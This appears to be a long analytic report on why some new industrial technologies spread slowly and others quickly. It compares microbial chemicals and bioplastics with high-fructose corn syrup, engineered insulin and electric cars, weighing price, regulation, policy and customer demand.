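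The table compares the main attempts of the past 25 years. Prices are approximate and date from when the plants were operating.

| Product and company | Main plant | Capacity, tonnes a year | Price per kg | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propanediol, DuPont and Tate & Lyle | Tennessee, 2006 | 45,000 at first | $2, about the same as its rival | Still operating under new owners |
| Polylactic acid, NatureWorks | Nebraska, 2002 | 140,000 | $2 to $3, against $1 to $1.50 for common plastics | Still operating |
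| Succinic acid, BioAmber | Ontario, 2015 | 30,000 | $2 to $3, about the same as its rival | Bankrupt in 2018 |
| Farnesene, Amyris | Brazil, 2012 | 1.2 million litres of tanks | Nearly $2 a litre to make, against $0.50 for diesel | Left the fuel business, bankrupt in 2023 |
| Artemisinin, Sanofi | Italy, 2013 | 60 | $350 to $400, against less than $250 from plants | Sanofi sold the factory in 2016 |
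| Polyhydroxyalkanoates, Metabolix | Iowa, 2010 | 50,000 | $5, against $1 for polyethylene | Partner left in 2012 |
| Polyhydroxyalkanoates, Danimer | Kentucky, 2020 | 29,000 after expansion | $5 or more, against $1 for polyethylene | Bankrupt in 2025 |

All six products reached commercial-scale production, so they were technically ready, unlike cellulosic ethanol when Congress required it. Their later histories depended mainly on costs and customers.

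### Propanediol and polylactic acid

Chemists had known since the 1940s that they could make a soft, stretchy polyester from propanediol, but it was too expensive to use in carpets and clothes. By the 1990s Shell and Degussa had found cheaper ways to make propanediol from petroleum. DuPont and the enzyme company Genencor gave *E. coli* genes from yeast and another bacterium, so that it made about half a kilogram of propanediol from each kilogram of sugar. At that yield, the sugar for a kilogram of propanediol costs about 70 cents.

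The molecule was an ordinary drop-in replacement for the petroleum-based version, but DuPont also owned the polyester business that used it, so the factory had a customer from the first day. DuPont's partner, Tate & Lyle, supplied sugar from its corn mill on the same site. DuPont sold its share to a Chinese textile company in 2022, and the plant still operates.

Polylactic acid, or PLA, was new to the mass market. Bacteria or yeast make lactic acid from sugar with little waste, and a chemical plant links the molecules into a clear, stiff plastic. Cargill and Dow opened the first large factory in 2002 through a joint venture that became NatureWorks. Dow left in 2005, and a Japanese partner joined in 2007 but left two years later. Cargill stayed, and in 2011 a Thai petrochemical company bought half the business.

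The plastic softens at about 60°C, so an ordinary PLA cup cannot hold hot coffee. NatureWorks took years to find enough uses that suited the material, such as cold-drink cups, tea bags and filament for 3D printers. It did not begin building a second large plant, in Thailand, until two decades after the first. PLA had a low sugar cost and some advantages, but NatureWorks probably also needed an owner as large and patient as Cargill.

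### Succinic acid

Succinic acid had the lowest sugar cost of the six, and the product it competed with sold for more than $2 a kilogram. But the world bought only about 40,000 tonnes a year, mostly for food additives, resins and drugs. Between 2012 and 2015, BioAmber and three competitors, Myriant, Reverdia and Succinity, built plants that could make more than 60,000 tonnes a year.

They expected a lower price to create new uses. The most important was as a raw material for butanediol, which goes into plastics and stretch fabrics and has a market of around 2 million tonnes. BioAmber had told investors that its succinic acid could compete even if oil fell to $35 a barrel. But by the time the Ontario plant opened, the price of oil had halved and Chinese factories were making cheap butanediol from coal. Converting the acid into butanediol also added another step.

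Genomatica, a Californian company, had meanwhile engineered bacteria to make butanediol directly. In 2025, Cargill and a German partner opened a $300 million plant in Iowa that uses this process. The plant should have a better chance than BioAmber did, because its customers already buy butanediol in large quantities, but it still has to compete with the Chinese producers.

### Farnesene and artemisinin

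Amyris, a Californian company, engineered yeast to make both products. Farnesene is an oily hydrocarbon that a refinery can easily convert into diesel or jet fuel. Amyris sold shares to the public in 2010 and forecast production of 40 million to 50 million litres for 2012, but it withdrew the forecast in February 2012. Its yeast eventually improved to make about 130 grams of farnesene a litre, but the sugar always cost too much for a fuel. In 2011, when raw sugar cost around 60 cents a kilogram, even a perfect yeast would have needed about $1.90 of sugar to make a kilogram of farnesene. A kilogram of diesel sold for about half that, even with oil above $100 a barrel. Amyris could buy cane juice for less than refined sugar, but the saving was too small to make the fuel profitable.

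The company turned to more expensive products, including squalane, a skin-cream ingredient that manufacturers used to extract from shark livers. Heavy spending on its own cosmetics brands then helped bankrupt it. It left bankruptcy in 2024 as a smaller, private business.

Artemisinin, a malaria drug ingredient, normally comes from a plant called sweet wormwood. Its price had swung between less than $200 and more than $1,000 a kilogram as farmers planted too much or too little. The Gates Foundation paid for research on a microbial source that would steady the supply. Amyris developed yeast that made a close chemical relative of artemisinin, which the French company Sanofi converted into artemisinin with a light-driven reaction.

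Sanofi started production in 2013, and the World Health Organization accepted the product that year. But farmers had planted more wormwood after the last shortage, and their price fell below $250 a kilogram, while Sanofi needed at least $350 to cover its costs. Sanofi made none in 2015. Sugar and petroleum were both trivial parts of the cost. The incumbents were farmers, who could increase supply within a year or two, far sooner than Sanofi could develop a new process.

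### Polyhydroxyalkanoates

Many bacteria store energy as grains of polyester, much as people store fat. These polyesters, known as PHAs, break down in soil and even in seawater, which almost no other plastic does. But the plastic forms inside the cells, so the factory has to break the cells open and wash the plastic clean. Moulding companies also have to adjust their machines, because PHA decomposes at temperatures only a little above its melting point.

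Metabolix, a Massachusetts company, built its Iowa plant with the grain company Archer Daniels Midland (ADM). The plastic cost about five times as much as polyethylene and sold slowly. ADM left the venture in January 2012 because it doubted the business would be profitable. Metabolix sold its PHA technology to a South Korean company in 2016 for $10 million.

Danimer, based in Georgia, tried again when many cities were banning plastic straws. It fed its bacteria canola oil, which costs more than sugar but yields more PHA per kilogram. The price of canola rose sharply in 2021 and 2022. After Danimer expanded its Kentucky factory, restaurant chains ordered more slowly than it had expected. The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 and sold its assets to a plastics manufacturer.

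### Regulation, testing and the green premium

Getting engineered microbes approved caused little of this delay. The US Environmental Protection Agency normally reviews a new industrial microbe within 90 days. It exempts many that stay inside closed tanks and are based on familiar species, such as *E. coli* K-12, baker's yeast and Weizmann's bacterium. Drug ingredients face stricter rules. NSCEB notes that once regulators have approved a manufacturing method, a company has less reason to improve it, because a change could bring more scrutiny. The Council on Competitiveness (2026) calls the American system for regulating biotechnology fragmented, but none of the six products failed while waiting for a permit.

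Customers' own tests add further delay. A food company that changes to a new plastic has to check how long its food keeps, whether anything leaches into it, and how fast its packing machines can run. These tests often take one to three years. At 8 percent interest, a plant as expensive as BioAmber's would cost its owners about $11 million in interest for each year it waited for orders. A drop-in product avoids most of these tests because it is chemically identical to what the customer already uses.

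Waste rules also weakened the case for biodegradable plastics. PLA breaks down within weeks in an industrial composter at about 60°C, but very slowly in a garden heap or the sea. Many composting facilities reject it because workers cannot easily tell it from ordinary plastic. American organic farming rules have also long excluded compost made with synthetic plastics, even biodegradable ones. Shoppers may therefore pay extra for a compostable cup that ends up in a landfill.

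The extra cost per item is small, but it adds up for a company that buys plastic in bulk. If PLA costs $1.30 a kilogram more than the plastic it competes with, a 25-gram container costs 3 cents more, and a company that buys a billion of them pays an extra $32 million a year. Customers and investors are wary of such "green premiums", according to the blog Century of Bio.

In July 2026 the Bio-based Industries Consortium, a European trade group, concluded that Europe had enough technology and lacked only rules that would stimulate demand. Its members would profit from such rules, but the conclusion is at least partly right. A plastic that costs twice as much will not replace its rival unless somebody requires or subsidizes it, and Europe requires almost no bio-based content in packaging. PlastXnow's *Darum kommen Biokunststoffe nur langsam in den Markt* (2026) gives reasons less flattering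 to the industry, including high costs, immature processes and unanswered questions about recycling.

A quota would increase demand, but its value would depend on whether bio-based packaging is better for the environment. The EU is still examining that question. A consultation that opened in October will inform its assessment, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on bio-based plastic packaging* (2026).

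### How much plastic is bio-based?

A bio-based plastic contains carbon from recently living plants or animals. It is not necessarily biodegradable, and some biodegradable plastics come from petroleum. Published market shares depend heavily on which plastics are counted.

The broadest count, nova-Institute's *Global Bio-based Polymer Market to Grow by 11 % Annually Until 2030* (2026), found that factories made 4.5 million tonnes of bio-based polymers in 2025, equal to about 1 percent of fossil-based production. Only 53 percent of the bio-based polymers' weight came from biological material. Microbes played little part in making more than half the total, which was cellulose acetate and epoxy resin. The biological ingredients of these two come mainly from wood pulp and from glycerol, a by-product of biodiesel.

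Nova-Institute's shares for individual plastics allow a rough estimate of what microbes contributed. PLA came to about 400,000 tonnes and polyethylene from ethanol to about 225,000. The polyester made with propanediol came to about 270,000 tonnes, but only 31 percent of that was bio-based. Together these three contained about 700,000 tonnes of material from fermentation, less than 0.2 percent of the 431 million tonnes of plastic the world produces each year. PHA and the remaining microbial plastics would add only a little.

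The trade association European Bioplastics uses a narrower list. Its *Bioplastics Market Development Update 2025* (2025) reported 1.67 million tonnes of production for 2025 and 2.31 million tonnes of capacity, about 0.5 percent of world plastics production. A year later the association reported capacity of 7.17 million tonnes. Most of the increase came from a new definition that includes biodegradable plastics made from petroleum. Under that definition, capacity in 2025 had been 5.43 million tonnes.

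Production in 2026 was 3.16 million tonnes, or 0.7 percent of all plastics, according to Il Bioeconomista's *Global bioplastics capacity reaches 7.17 million tonnes, but Europe risks falling behind* (2026). The article also reports that bio-based factories ran at 71 percent of capacity, and factories making biodegradable plastics from petroleum at 31 percent. If x is the bio-based capacity in millions of tonnes, then

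0.71x + 0.31(7.17 − x) = 3.16, so x is about 2.3

That implies bio-based production of about 1.7 million tonnes, almost the same as in 2025. The percentages are rounded and the association has revised its methods, so production may have risen or fallen slightly. But the new headline figure is not evidence that bio-based plastics grew quickly in 2026.

Forecasters expect faster growth. In February nova-Institute predicted that capacity would grow by 11 percent a year and that the bio-based share would reach 2 percent by 2030, with Europe and North America growing fastest. By December companies had moved planned European projects for bio-based polyethylene and polypropylene to China, and Europe was growing more slowly than earlier forecasts had predicted.

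### Does the United States need more tanks?

NSCEB argues that the biggest obstacle for American biotechnology companies is proving that they can make their products at scale. Researchers are inventing products faster than companies are adding manufacturing capacity, and many firms go abroad for their trials. Most factories also suit only one type of product, so a vaccine plant cannot easily switch to chemicals.

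The commission wants Congress to pay for a network of shared precommercial plants that charge companies for access. Its model is a pilot plant in Ghent, Belgium, that covers its operating costs mainly from user fees. A bill in the U.S. House would establish at least three such plants, with tanks of 1,500 to more than 75,000 litres. The commission has also asked for at least $15 billion of federal spending on biotechnology over five years, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *US biomanufacturing needs cohesive strategy to compete with China, says commission*. The commission reported in its account of its work in 2025 that 21 of its legislative provisions had become law.

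Shared plants could save small companies from spending $100 million to learn that a process does not work. They would help less with the problems that ended most of the failed ventures. BioAmber, Metabolix and Danimer all had large tanks but too few customers. Chinese makers of biodegradable plastics have plenty of capacity, and Chemical Industry Digest reports that some Chinese PLA plants have run well below capacity. The commission is probably right that there are too few places to test a process, but that does not mean there is a shortage of full-scale plants for making cheap plastics.

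### AI-designed enzymes and strains

No company appears to have published a before-and-after comparison showing that an AI-designed enzyme or microbe lowered a factory's costs. Most of the measured gains come from laboratories. In 2020, for instance, Danish and American researchers used machine learning to choose how strongly yeast should express certain genes. Their best design produced up to 74 percent more of the amino acid tryptophan than the best strain in the training data.

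AI could make the design work cheaper. Developing the propanediol microbe took 575 person-years, according to an often-repeated estimate. At $200,000 per person-year, that is $115 million, which would add about 26 cents to the price of each kilogram if DuPont recovered it over 20 years at an 8 percent return. Eliminating all that labour would cut the price by about an eighth. The saving might matter more for a product made in small quantities, because the design cost is spread over fewer kilograms. Faster design would also let companies test many more ideas.

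A better microbe helps most when the present one is poor. *Valorizing waste streams to enhance sustainability and economics in microbial oil production* models a large factory in southeast Asia that makes a substitute for palm oil. Palm oil sells for $875 a tonne. The substitute costs $3,315 a tonne with a weak strain and $1,645 with the best concentration that researchers have reported. AI might help a company make that improvement, but a microbe at the theoretical limit would lower the cost by only another 11 percent, to $1,469, which is still two-thirds more than palm oil.

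The Californian company Zymergen made the most ambitious commercial attempt to design microbes with machine learning and robots. It raised about $500 million by selling shares in April 2021, largely on the promise of a film for folding phone screens. In August it told investors to expect no product revenue that year, because customers were having trouble using the film in their factories. The first version of the film contained no ingredient made by fermentation. Zymergen had planned to switch to a microbial ingredient later, but a competitor, Ginkgo Bioworks, bought the company in 2022 for about $300 million in shares.

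## Three products that spread quickly: corn syrup, engineered insulin and electric cars

Some new technologies displace old ones within a decade or two, unlike reactors, stalk ethanol and bioplastics. In the United States, corn syrup made with enzymes took about a third of the sweetener market between 1970 and 1985. Human insulin from engineered bacteria replaced most insulin from pigs and cattle in under 20 years. Electric cars went from almost none of the world's new cars in 2010 to a quarter in 2025.

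### High-fructose corn syrup

Table sugar is half glucose and half fructose. Corn starch yields only glucose, which tastes less sweet, so corn refiners could not sell glucose syrup as a full substitute for sugar. The enzyme glucose isomerase can rearrange glucose into fructose. American researchers described such a reaction in 1957, but cane sugar was cheap and the new process was expensive (Smith 2004, *High-Fructose Corn Syrup*). Japanese government scientists found a more practical enzyme in the 1960s, and an Iowa corn refiner began selling syrup containing fructose in 1967.

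As in an ethanol distillery, other enzymes first cut the starch into glucose. The glucose syrup then flows through a column of solid particles with isomerase fixed to them, and comes out with 42 percent fructose. Because the enzyme is fixed in place, the refiner can use it for weeks instead of once. The refiner then concentrates some of the fructose and blends it back in to make a syrup with 55 percent, which is about as sweet as sugar in a soft drink. Glucose and fructose contain the same atoms, so almost none of the raw material is wasted, whereas microbes making fuels or plastics lose much of their sugar.

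The table gives approximate American supplies in pounds per person. The last column is corn syrup's share of all caloric sweeteners, which also include honey and ordinary glucose syrup.

| Year | High-fructose corn syrup | Cane and beet sugar | Corn syrup's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 0.5 | 102 | Less than 1% |
| 1975 | 5 | 89 | 4% |
| 1980 | 19 | 84 | 16% |
| 1985 | 45 | 63 | 35% |
| 1999 | 64 | 66 | 42% |

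All corn sweeteners together had half the market by the mid-1980s, a share sometimes credited to high-fructose syrup alone. If high-fructose syrup's maximum share was 42 percent, its figures for 1975 and 1985 fit a logistic curve that rises from 10 to 90 percent of that maximum in about 11 years.

Soft-drink companies made this speed possible. Their bottlers already stored liquid sugar in tanks and pumped it through pipes, so they could use the syrup with few changes. A few companies also controlled the recipes for most of the market. Coca-Cola began its switch around 1980 and had largely finished by 1984, according to History Editorial Network's *Coca-Cola switched to high-fructose corn syrup*. The company could start with a mixture of syrup and sugar, which made the change easy to test and reverse.

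Tiny savings on each drink added up to a large sum for the company. A can of cola contains about 39 grams of sweetener, so a syrup that costs 5 cents a pound less than sugar saves about 0.4 cents a can. On 10 billion cans a year, that is $43 million. Bioplastics, by contrast, cost buyers a few cents more per container.

### Did sugar quotas create the market?

American policy kept sugar expensive for much of this period. Ballinger, a government economist writing in 1975, concluded that the old system of sugar quotas had encouraged substitutes by keeping prices high and stable. That system ended in 1974, when a world shortage briefly pushed raw sugar above 60 cents a pound. *Sugar* (Barry, Angelo and colleagues, 1990) reports that new import quotas have limited supplies since May 1982. The Hustle's *How corn syrup took over America* reports that American sugar has often cost twice the world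 price since then.

The 1982 quotas explain much of corn syrup's later growth, although it already had about a fifth of the market when they began. In 1985 raw sugar cost about 4 cents a pound on the world market and 20 cents in the United States. No refiner could have made corn syrup for 4 cents, so with free trade the soft-drink companies would probably have gone back to sugar. Instead, Barry and colleagues found, sugar imports fell from more than 4 million short tons a year in 1979–81 to about 1 million in 1988. Farm programmes also made corn cheaper, although better crop varieties probably did more.

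Europe had access to the same process, and it worked equally well there, but in the late 1970s its governments set production quotas for the syrup to protect their sugar-beet farmers. The quotas kept the syrup to about 5 percent of the sweetener market until they ended in 2017. Adoption differed between the two continents mainly because their rules protected different farmers.

Bakers and households often need dry crystals rather than syrup, which helps explain why sugar kept more than two-fifths of the American market. Consumers later turned against corn syrup, and deliveries in 2018 were 26 percent lower than in 2002, according to FERN's *Corn sweetener loses its luster, and its customers*. Sterk (2021), in the trade-press article *HFCS history shows challenges, perseverance*, blames controversial research and allegedly biased news reports. Food companies switched back to sugar as easily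 as they had adopted the syrup.

### Human insulin from bacteria

People with type 1 diabetes die without injections of insulin, a hormone that controls blood sugar. Eli Lilly, an American drug company, had sold insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle since 1923. Each kilogram of insulin took about 8 tonnes of glands, and the supply of glands depended on how much meat people ate. In the 1970s, some diabetes experts feared that there would eventually be too few glands to treat every patient.

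In 1978, scientists at the City of Hope medical centre and Genentech, a two-year-old Californian company, made human insulin in *E. coli*. Insulin consists of two short chains of amino acids. The scientists built a gene for each chain, put the genes into separate batches of bacteria, and joined the chains after purifying them. Lilly licensed the method and adapted it for production in large tanks.

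Lilly applied for American approval in May 1982 and received it in October. The Food and Drug Administration usually took well over a year to review a new drug, and this was the first one made by genetically engineered microbes. But doctors had 60 years of experience with insulin, and chemists could show that the bacterial version matched the human hormone, so regulators had few doubts about what the drug would do.

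The new insulin initially cost more than most animal insulin. It offered only a modest medical benefit to patients who were already doing well, because manufacturers had learned to purify pork insulin, though some patients had fewer allergic reactions. Human insulin could also be made without engineered microbes. Pork insulin differs from it by one amino acid, and in 1982 Novo, a Danish competitor, began selling a version in which it had replaced that amino acid chemically. Novo switched to engineered yeast later in the decade.

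Insulin makers could afford a new process because patients need so little of the drug. Someone who injects 40 units a day uses about half a gram a year, so one tonne supplies 2 million people. If a litre of culture yielded a gram of finished insulin, a single 50,000-litre tank could make that tonne in 20 batches. At roughly $10 for a vial of 1,000 units, a typical price in the early 1980s, insulin sold for about $290,000 a kilogram. That is around 100,000 times the price of the succinic acid that BioAmber went bankrupt making, so the cost of sugar hardly mattered and even a poor yield could be profitable.

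### How long animal insulin lasted

The new human insulin came in the same kind of vials and worked with the same syringes. But patients who switched had to watch for changes in blood sugar, and many doctors saw no reason to change a treatment that worked. They could prescribe human insulin to newly diagnosed patients and keep existing patients on their old insulin, so it dominated new patients' prescriptions before it dominated the whole market.

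Most British patients had switched to human insulin by the end of the 1980s. Some reported that they no longer felt the usual warning signs of low blood sugar. Later reviews of clinical trials found no clear difference between human and animal insulin, but many of the trials were small. Patients' groups campaigned to keep animal insulin available. By 2000, more than 95 percent of American adults with type 2 diabetes who used insulin were getting the human kind. Within another ten years, most of them had switched to modified versions of the molecule, which microbes also make.

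The small number of manufacturers probably mattered more than doctors' preferences. Lilly had about four-fifths of the American market when it introduced human insulin, so it lost little by replacing its own product and could eventually withdraw animal insulin. It stopped selling beef insulin in the United States in the late 1990s and pork insulin in the mid-2000s, more than 20 years after human insulin was approved. A British supplier sold pork insulin into the 2020s. Oil companies had no comparable reason to retire petrol in favour of someone else's fuel.

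### The first electric cars

Electric cars had a promising start. American factories made about 4,200 cars in 1900, of which 38 percent were electric, 40 percent ran on steam and 22 percent on petrol. Electric cars were quiet, did not need cranking by hand, and suited short trips in cities. But their lead-acid batteries were heavy and stored little energy, and few homes outside cities had electricity to charge them.

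Petrol cars then improved much faster. By 1912 a petrol car cost about $650, compared with $1,750 for an electric roadster, and Cadillac had introduced an electric starter that replaced the hand crank. Motorists could also buy petrol almost anywhere, while an electric car had to stay within reach of a charger. Electric cars had nearly disappeared by the 1930s.

### Cheaper batteries

Lithium-ion batteries store several times as much energy per kilogram as lead-acid batteries. Sony first sold them in 1991, for portable electronics. The average price of a battery pack was still $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010, according to McKerracher, who heads transport research at the consultancy BloombergNEF. At that price, a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery would have cost $88,000 and a 10-watt-hour phone battery $15. Phone and laptop buyers could therefore pay for much of the early production experience,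 so carmakers did not have to finance all of it.

By 2025 the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack had fallen to $108 per kilowatt-hour. Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that it rose 5 percent in 2026, to $117, partly because of tariffs and strong demand for grid batteries. This was only the second annual increase since 2010. Adjusted for inflation, the price is still 92 percent lower than in 2010, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). At a learning rate of 20 percent, a fall of that size takes about 11 doublings of cumulative production, which is realistic for small, identical cells but not for large reactors.

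Battery pack prices still vary by region. In 2026 they averaged $88 per kilowatt-hour in China and $145 in North America, a difference of about $3,400 for a 60-kilowatt-hour pack.

### Policy in Norway and China

Norway taxed petrol cars heavily and exempted electric ones. In the late 2010s a petrol Volkswagen Golf cost about €22,000 before tax and the electric version €33,000. Tax raised the price of the petrol car to €34,000 but added nothing to the price of the electric one. WIPO's *Diffusion of clean technologies* notes that successive governments kept the policy, and that Norway had no carmakers to lobby against high taxes on petrol cars. Sustained investment in public chargers also helped.

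China combined subsidies and tax exemptions for buyers with support for battery factories and charging networks. Some cities also made it much easier to get a licence plate for an electric car. The government reduced its subsidies as costs fell. In 2025 nearly 70 percent of the battery cars sold in China were cheaper than comparable petrol cars even before incentives, up from around half in 2021, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). Small electric cars had replaced almost all of their petrol competitors.

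The table shows the electric share of new cars in each of three years and the electric share of all cars on the road at the end of 2025. Plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine, count as electric. The 2025 figures are from the IEA, except the American share on the road, which is a rough estimate.

| Market | New cars, 2015 | New cars, 2020 | New cars, 2025 | Cars on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
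| Norway | 22% | 75% | 97% | More than a third |
| China | 1% | 6% | 55% | 13% |
| Europe | 1% | 10% | 28% | 5% |
| United States | 1% | 2% | Just under 10% | About 3% |
| World | Less than 1% | 4% | 25% | 5% |

The Norwegian figures for 2015 and 2020 imply that electric cars went from 10 to 90 percent of sales in about nine years, slightly faster than corn syrup approached its own ceiling. Millions of households had to decide separately, but each could buy a car without waiting for the others. Drivers used existing roads and electricity supplies, and many could charge at home. The main complementary investment was in public chargers, whose number worldwide grew from fewer than 1 million in 2018 to more than 5 million in 2024, according to WIPO.

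Electric vehicles are spreading faster in some places than others. In Norway, 97.7 percent of new cars were electric in November 2026 (*Gut 20.000 neue E-Autos*, 2026), but only 44.9 percent of new vans were electric in August (Ackx, *Norway hits record 98.7% electric new cars in August*, 2026). The IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026) forecasts that 29 percent of new cars sold worldwide in 2026 will be electric. It expects the share in China to exceed 60 percent because total car sales there are falling while electric car sales stay flat.

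### How much oil electric vehicles displace

The IEA estimates that electric vehicles displaced about 1.7 million barrels of oil a day in 2025. That is more than four times the 0.4 million displaced in 2020 (Aris, 2026, *China-led EV boom cuts global oil demand by 1.7mn barrels a day*). But it is only 1.6 percent of world oil demand, and less than 4 percent of the oil that road vehicles would otherwise have burned.

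The main reason is that electric cars make up a quarter of sales but only a twentieth of the cars on the road. Electric cars alone displaced about 1.2 million barrels of oil a day in 2025. With around 80 million in use, each saved about 2.4 litres a day. At that rate, the 20 million sold in a year save only another 0.3 million barrels a day, compared with the roughly 45 million that road vehicles burn. Many plug-in hybrids also run partly on petrol, and a car bought in December saves almost nothing that year.

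These estimates compare actual oil use with what people would have used if their vehicles had run on petrol or diesel. Oil use can therefore rise while displacement grows. Vehicles worldwide travelled nearly 25 percent farther in 2025 than in 2015, so electric cars have done more to slow the growth of oil use than to reduce it. The effect is larger in China, where road vehicles used about 15 percent less oil in 2025 than they would have if none had been electric.

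BloombergNEF puts the 2025 figure higher, at 2.3 million barrels a day, according to Bloomberg Government's *EVs Avoided Use of 2.3 Million Barrels of Oil Per Day* (2026). It attributes 1.1 million of these to two- and three-wheelers and only 0.74 million to passenger cars, according to EcoPolitic's *Electric cars saved the world 2.3 million barrels of oil per day*. The IEA attributes about 80 percent of its smaller total to cars and vans. Such estimates depend partly on guessing what people would have used instead, since someone on an electric scooter might otherwise have taken a petrol scooter, a bicycle or a bus. The IEA's figure for cars seems more plausible, because BloombergNEF's would mean that each electric car saves only about 540 litres a year, which is low even allowing for plug-in hybrids.

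The IEA expects oil displacement to reach about 5 million barrels a day by 2030 under current policies. But BloombergNEF's *Electric Vehicle Outlook 2026* (2026) forecasts that electric cars will not outnumber combustion cars on the road until 2047.

### The United States and other slow markets

American buyers lost a federal tax credit of up to $7,500 at the end of September 2025. Electric car sales in the next quarter were 45 percent lower than a year earlier, partly because people had hurried to buy before the deadline. The market has recovered only a little. Battery cars made up 6.4 percent of new vehicle sales in the third quarter of 2026, compared with more than 10 percent in the last quarter of the credit, according to Cox Automotive's *EV Sales in the U.S. Continue to Rise* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. New Light-Duty Vehicle Sales Tilt Toward Conventional Hybrids* (2026) reports that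 the share of conventional hybrids, which never plug in, rose to 16 percent.

Price explains much of this. A battery-powered SUV cost nearly 25 percent more than a petrol one in the United States in 2025, and a 100 percent tariff keeps out cheaper Chinese cars. Politics matters too. WIPO cites research showing that the most Democratic tenth of American counties bought about half of the country's new electric cars between 2012 and 2023. The pattern persisted after the researchers accounted for income, population density and petrol prices. Range should be less of an obstacle than many drivers fear, because the average American car travels about 65 kilometres a day and the average new battery car can go almost 380 on a charge.

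Sales also fell in other places where governments withdrew support, by 70 percent in New Zealand in 2024 and by more than 30 percent in Canada in 2025. In Japan, electric cars have less than 3 percent of the market despite subsidies, because local carmakers concentrated on hybrids and many people live in apartments without a place to charge.

### A costly success?

Critics of subsidies can point to these reversals as evidence that much of the demand depended on subsidies. Scott Kennedy, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated that China spent about $230 billion supporting electric vehicles between 2009 and 2023, or roughly $9,000 per vehicle sold. Early subsidies also went mostly to well-off households, because those households bought most of the cars.

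The American tax credit was poor value if judged only by the oil it saved directly. A typical American petrol car burns about 10 barrels' worth of petrol a year, or 150 over 15 years, so a $7,500 credit costs $50 per barrel saved. If half the buyers would have chosen an electric car anyway, the cost doubles to $100. WIPO cites an estimate that, compared with having no credit, the 2022 version produced only about $1.02 in benefits per dollar spent.

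But these calculations mainly count the cars that a subsidy helps to sell. Large, predictable markets also helped battery makers lower their costs, and buyers in countries that paid little towards this now benefit. The IEA reports that electric cars in Thailand have cost about the same as petrol cars for the past two years. Chinese support per vehicle fell from almost $14,000 in 2018 to less than $4,600 in 2023, by Kennedy's estimate, while sales rose rapidly. Without car subsidies, battery costs would still have fallen, since phones and laptops needed batteries too, but probably more slowly.

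The Chinese programme therefore looks expensive but successful, while the American credit is harder to defend. Norway's policy will soon get a clearer test, because in 2026 the government limited its purchase-tax exemption to battery cars costing 300,000 kroner (about $28,000) or less, and it plans to end the exemption in 2028.

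## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Buyers could start small with corn syrup, human insulin and electric cars. They could also start small with bioplastics, which still have less than 1 percent of the plastics market, so an easy trial cannot fully explain why a technology spreads. The table compares the main cases. Where it lists "a factory" as the money at risk, the producer usually had to spend $100 million or more.

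| Case | Money at risk per unit | Fit with existing equipment | Whose consent | Price against the incumbent | Did costs fall with experience? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French reactors | Billions of dollars | Good | National government | Probably lower than oil after 1973 | No | 58 built |
| American reactors | Billions of dollars | Good | Regulators and courts | Competitive, then higher | No | More than 100 cancelled |
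| Small reactors | Billions of dollars | Good | National regulator | Higher | Too early to tell | One project cancelled, one late |
| Reactor steam for Dow | Billions of dollars | Needs a reactor nearby | National regulator | Higher than gas | None finished | One converted to gas, one undecided |
| Nuclear merchant ships | $47 million for the Savannah | Poor | Every country visited | Higher | Too few built | Only four ships |
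| Ethanol from plant waste | $275 million to $500 million | Good for the fuel, poor for the stalks | Few | Higher without credits | Too few built | Most plants closed |
| Corn ethanol | About $100 million | Good up to a tenth of petrol | Few | Close, with a mandate | Yes | About a tenth of American petrol |
| Propanediol | A factory | Drop-in | Few | Same | Not published | Still operating |
| Succinic acid | $141 million | Drop-in, small market | Few | Same | Closed too soon | Bankrupt |
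| Polylactic acid | A factory | Fair | Customers, after tests | About double | Not published | Operating, small share |
| PHA plastics | A factory | Fair | Customers, after tests | About five times | No clear sign | Both main ventures failed |
| Farnesene as fuel | A factory | Nearly drop-in | Few | About four times | Yes, but not enough | Abandoned |
| Microbial artemisinin | A factory | Drop-in | Health regulators | At least 40 percent higher | Closed too soon | Factory sold |
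| Corn syrup | A factory, or a tankload for the buyer | Good in drinks | A few drinks companies | Lower, behind sugar quotas | Not published | Two-fifths of American sweeteners |
| Human insulin | A factory, or a vial for the patient | Good | Drug regulators and doctors | Slightly higher at first | Not published | Nearly the whole market |
| Electric cars | One car | Good, but needs chargers | Only the buyer | Higher, now lower in China | Yes | A quarter of new cars |

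### Testing the explanations

Price separates the successes from the failures better than any other factor in the table. Nine products cost clearly more than the incumbent, and eight of them failed, stalled or stayed small. The exception is insulin, because a typical patient's supply cost only about $150 a year in the early 1980s. Four of the five products that roughly matched or undercut the incumbent took hold, while the fifth, succinic acid, ran out of customers. In the other two cases, the price changed over time. American utilities stopped ordering reactors as costs rose and demand slowed, and Chinese drivers bought electric cars in large numbers as they became cheaper.

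High cost can also result from slow diffusion, because a product that nobody buys does not get cheaper with practice. Cost explains the farnesene case most convincingly, since the sugar alone cost more than diesel. It is a less convincing explanation for nuclear ships and stalk ethanol, whose builders stopped after a handful of attempts. Governments also influence prices, as Norway did with car taxes and the United States with sugar quotas.

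Regulation can explain the slow spread of American reactors in the 1970s and 1980s and of corn syrup in Europe, where quotas held it back. It does not explain the failure of NuScale, which lost its customers even though it had won its licence, or of the microbial chemicals, none of which failed while waiting for a permit. One of the world's stricter regulators approved insulin in five months.

Public opposition led governments to close working reactors in Germany and Italy, and it kept the Japanese nuclear ship Mutsu out of its home port. In France, large protests did not stop reactor construction. Public opposition explains little about the microbial products, since consumers turned against corn syrup only after it was already widely used.

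A lack of complementary investment fits some of the cases. Nuclear ships had too few ports and repair yards, stalk ethanol had no established supply of stalks, and some Japanese apartment dwellers had no chargers for electric cars. But farnesene, artemisinin and succinic acid all failed despite being drop-in products or close to it. Compatibility with existing systems removes one obstacle to adoption but does not give customers a reason to buy.

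Unstable policy can explain why American electric car sales fell after the tax credit ended, and probably why nobody built a second round of stalk ethanol plants. It does not explain why the first plants broke down, or why French reactor costs rose under a steady national programme. The IEA says the key factor in moving new energy technologies from scale-up to adoption is dependable demand, in the form of firm purchase contracts. That fits NuScale, which found too few buyers, and DuPont, which used its own propanediol.

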